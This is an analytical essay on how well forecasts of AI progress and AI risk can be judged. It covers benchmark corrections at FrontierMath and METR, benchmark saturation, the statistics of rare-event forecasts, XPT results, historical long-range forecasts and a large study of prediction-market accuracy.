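Some questions become hard to score because the test they refer to changes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test, found errors in 42% of the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. If half of those errors caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 79% on the old set. Before the correction, LEAP's experts had forecast a best score of 75% for 2030. Part of their apparent error could therefore come from the correction, but measuring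 how much would require running the same models on both versions.

METR has revised its time horizons too. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, it reported in March 2026 that a fix had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR later measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, just above the public's forecast for the end of 2026. A 20% cut would lower that to about 2 hours 29 minutes, well below the forecast.

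METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, which include too few long ones. This could affect LEAP's question about when AI will reach eight hours at an 80% success rate. A model's horizon at 80% is usually several times shorter than at 50%, so a model that reaches eight hours at 80% will probably be past 16 hours at 50%. Unless METR builds harder tasks, there may be no reliable way to judge the panel's forecasts when they resolve.

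Even a sound test may stop being useful before a long-range question about it resolves. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems get close to full marks. They also report that test problems have turned up in training data, which lets a system score well by remembering answers. If a test saturates in two years, the result of a five-year question about it mostly shows whether AI reached the ceiling, and we can't use it to distinguish someone who expected that in 2027 from someone who expected it in 2030. Companies can also drop a measure, as OpenAI did with the persuasion rating in AI Digest's survey.

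Organisers can reduce these problems by naming the version of the test in the question and saying what happens if the maintainers correct it. But a frozen version will saturate and may leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend secret problem sets and tests with new problems every month. Both resist leaks, but the new problems may be harder or easier than the old ones. For a question that has to last until 2030, asking when AI will reach each of several levels of difficulty is probably better than asking for a score on one test.

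### From a test score to an effect in the world

A panel could forecast every test score correctly and still be wrong about jobs or safety. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it changes society, and a forecaster can understand one of these without understanding the others.

Most of the variation in the economists' forecasts of American growth came from uncertainty about how the economy would perform at any given level of AI ability. A correct growth forecast is therefore little evidence that the forecaster understands AI.

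This also limits what we can infer about extinction risk from the forecasting misses on MATH and FrontierMath. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, and thought the risk was low partly because they expected it to spread slowly. High mathematics scores don't contradict that view. Revenue and use at work are better tests of it, and both were above forecast at the end of 2025. This is only modest evidence against the sceptics, because AI use in 5.7% of working hours is compatible with a very slow spread.

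Asking the same people about AI's abilities, use and effects in the same years would help show where their forecasts go wrong. If a panellist gets the abilities right but the effects wrong, the error must lie in how they expected one to lead to the other. LEAP already asks about all three, but in different surveys and often for different dates.

### How many events it takes to tell 0.4% from 3%

The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and its AI experts put it at 3%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.6% and the experts 97%, a ratio of about 1.03 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. That outcome would therefore provide very little evidence about which group had been right.

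Telling a 0.4% probability from a 3% one would take a large set of comparable dangers. With 200 independent dangers, we would expect about one to happen if each had a 0.4% chance, and six if each had a 3% chance. A simple rule is to accept the higher number if at least three happen. This rule is wrong about 5% of the time when 0.4% is right and 6% of the time when 3% is right. With only 20 dangers, there is a 54% chance that none happens even if 3% is right, so a record with no events would only weakly support the lower number.

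The logarithmic score favors the more accurate forecaster in the long run, but luck heavily affects scores before then. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of dangers a 0.4% chance and another gives each 3%. The first scores 0.026 higher each time a danger fails to appear and 2.0 lower each time one appears, so a single occurrence cancels the lead built up over about 76 non-occurrences. A tournament with a few dozen questions about rare events may therefore simply reward whoever was lucky.

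Organisers can't observe 200 independent centuries to check forecasts of human extinction, but they can ask about many smaller dangers that each have perhaps one chance in 200 of happening in a given year, such as particular epidemics, accidents or cyberattacks. The results would show which forecasters can tell a risk of one in 200 from one in 30. That skill might not carry over to extinction, but there is little reason to trust the extinction estimates of forecasters who lack it for epidemics.

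### Whether accurate people see the future differently

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future well take a particular view of the far future. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

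One can't use the short-range record to choose between the optimists and the pessimists, since both groups include accurate forecasters. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for forecasting 2100, because nobody knows yet who is right.

The accuracy scores were also noisy, and noise hides correlations. If luck accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would shrink to

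0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16

Roughly 110 people completed the tournament. In a group of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so FRI could have missed a real but moderate correlation.

Combining all 38 questions may also have hidden a correlation that favours the people who worry about AI. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on green technology, so the AI questions alone might show such a correlation. But it would be based on four related outcomes, which provide only about as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

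When the 2030 questions resolve, FRI plans to check whether people who are good at forecasting five to eight years ahead differ from other forecasters in their views of existential risk. Those results will be more relevant to forecasts for 2100 than the current ones, because following the news isn't enough to forecast accurately eight years ahead.

### Old forecasts with known outcomes

A few long-range forecasts are old enough to check. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses judgments that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 from specialists and generalists, who estimated the chance that certain events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change.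 Accuracy also fell faster over time on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

This is the best evidence that short-range results are informative about long-range ones. If specialists beat generalists on five-year forecasts, knowledge of the subject probably helps, and some of that advantage seems to last. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give forecasters what they call "a sporting chance". AI is nearly the opposite, changing quickly and often. The 1988 forecasts were also made shortly before the Soviet Union's breakup changed many borders at once, so the outcomes were probably correlated, much like scores on AI tests.

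Researchers have learned surprisingly little from other old forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts with horizons of at least ten years in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He found that forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to judge and had rarely said how confident they were. Even for precise forecasts, the information needed to check them could be missing, for example because an agency had stopped measuring something reliably. FrontierMath presents a similar problem over a shorter period.

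One forecast in the review shows why the missing probabilities matter. In 1980, forecasters predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Whether it was a good forecast depends on how sure the forecasters were. A range of 6.0 to 6.7 billion would have included the actual figure, while a range of 6.3 to 6.4 billion would have missed it, and we don't know what range they would have given.

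In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and much like the dates that had already passed without human-level AI. The comparison with passed dates is skewed, because only early dates could have failed by 2012. The similarity between experts and non-experts is more worrying because it suggests that the experts' knowledge had little effect on their dates, though it can't show that the dates were wrong.

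These older forecasts look little like modern panel forecasts, which have quantiles, resolution rules and deadlines. The old record is poor mainly because people didn't write down the details needed to judge their forecasts, and today's organisers have fixed that. In 2040, we should be able to learn much more from LEAP than Muehlhauser could learn from the forecasts of the 1970s.

### A million forecasts from open platforms

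Researchers have far more data on shorter horizons. In October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues published a study in PNAS of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts span ten years, twelve subjects and horizons from a few hours to several years.

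The forecasts were well calibrated overall, even a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy rose as the event approached, mostly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Gilead confirmed in a Globes interview (*החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*) that forecasts of more distant events are less accurate.

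A platform can do better than this calibration alone by also distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, although the economist Tabarrok (2026) writes of it in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, "Can’t beat that." As horizons lengthen, a platform can stay calibrated by moving every forecast towards the historical average. That may be the right approach for 2050, but it won't help anyone decide which events to prepare for.

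The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded from the early calibration that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The abstract of the published version, as quoted by Tabarrok, refers more cautiously to "meaningful information about real-world uncertainty" and adds that the platforms tend to err in some highly consequential areas. The caution is justified, because a forecast made a quarter of the way through a 40-day contract looks only 30 days ahead, which is very short for long-range forecasting. Gilead also told Globes that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics.

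The study covers only resolved questions, which may affect its results at the longest horizons. A contract that opened in 2025 on whether something will happen by 2030 can be in the data only if it closed early, which usually means the event happened. Few of the million forecasts can be on such contracts, so they probably don't change the overall result much, but they could make up a sizable share of the forecasts with horizons of several years.

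The PNAS study found that the platforms gave technology events too high a probability, whereas the panels' forecasts of AI test scores were too low. Early resolution can't explain the platforms' error, since it would make their probabilities look too low. A likelier reason for the difference is that the two sets of questions have little in common. A typical technology question on a platform might be whether a company will launch a product by June, and companies are often late, while a typical panel question is how high a score will go. Lowering forecasts of AI progress because of the PNAS result would have made most of the recent ones worse.

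### How far a short-range record helps

One fair argument for relying on short-range records is that nobody has a record of forecasting AI decades ahead, and the alternatives, reputation and eloquence, have not been good guides to accuracy. A short-range record does at least screen out careless forecasters, since the XPT's participants were far more accurate than educated members of the public. There is also a strong argument for using short-range records to judge forecasts of dates, because a forecast for 2040 implies something about 2028. If one person expects human-level AI in 2031 and another in 2060, they should already disagree about the next two years, and whoever is wrong about those years is probably wrong about the later date too.

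The argument is weaker for the risk of extinction, where FRI found no short-range question that would much reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions lasting up to about 300 days, while a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 is for a date about 95 times as far ahead.

Superforecasters' habit of starting from base rates may also work poorly for AI. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that reasoning from a big idea works better in this field, such as the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The superforecasters' results on AI in the XPT are consistent with this possibility. But big ideas usually predict less well than base rates, which is why base rates are well regarded, and people tend to learn which idea was the exception only afterwards.

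*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the XPT's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls", because every forecast depends on a chain of conditions whose number grows exponentially with time. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. Nobody in 1980 could have foreseen the wars, famines and medical advances of the next twenty years, yet the population forecast came within 4%, because many of the surprises were small and cancelled out. Whether long-range forecasting works depends on whether surprises cancel out or build on one another. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think the surprises will build on one another. If they are right, AI is among the worst subjects for long-range forecasting.

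AI systems may offer a way to test long-range forecasting without waiting for the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. Forecasting companies already do something similar over short periods. According to the Hindustan Times, they give their systems snapshots of old data, rerun past questions and learn from the mistakes. A system with no information from after 1990 could make thousands of 25-year forecasts in a day, but its makers would have to be sure that no later information had been included. All of those forecasts would also cover the same 25 years, so a single surprise like the end of the Soviet Union would make many of them wrong at once.
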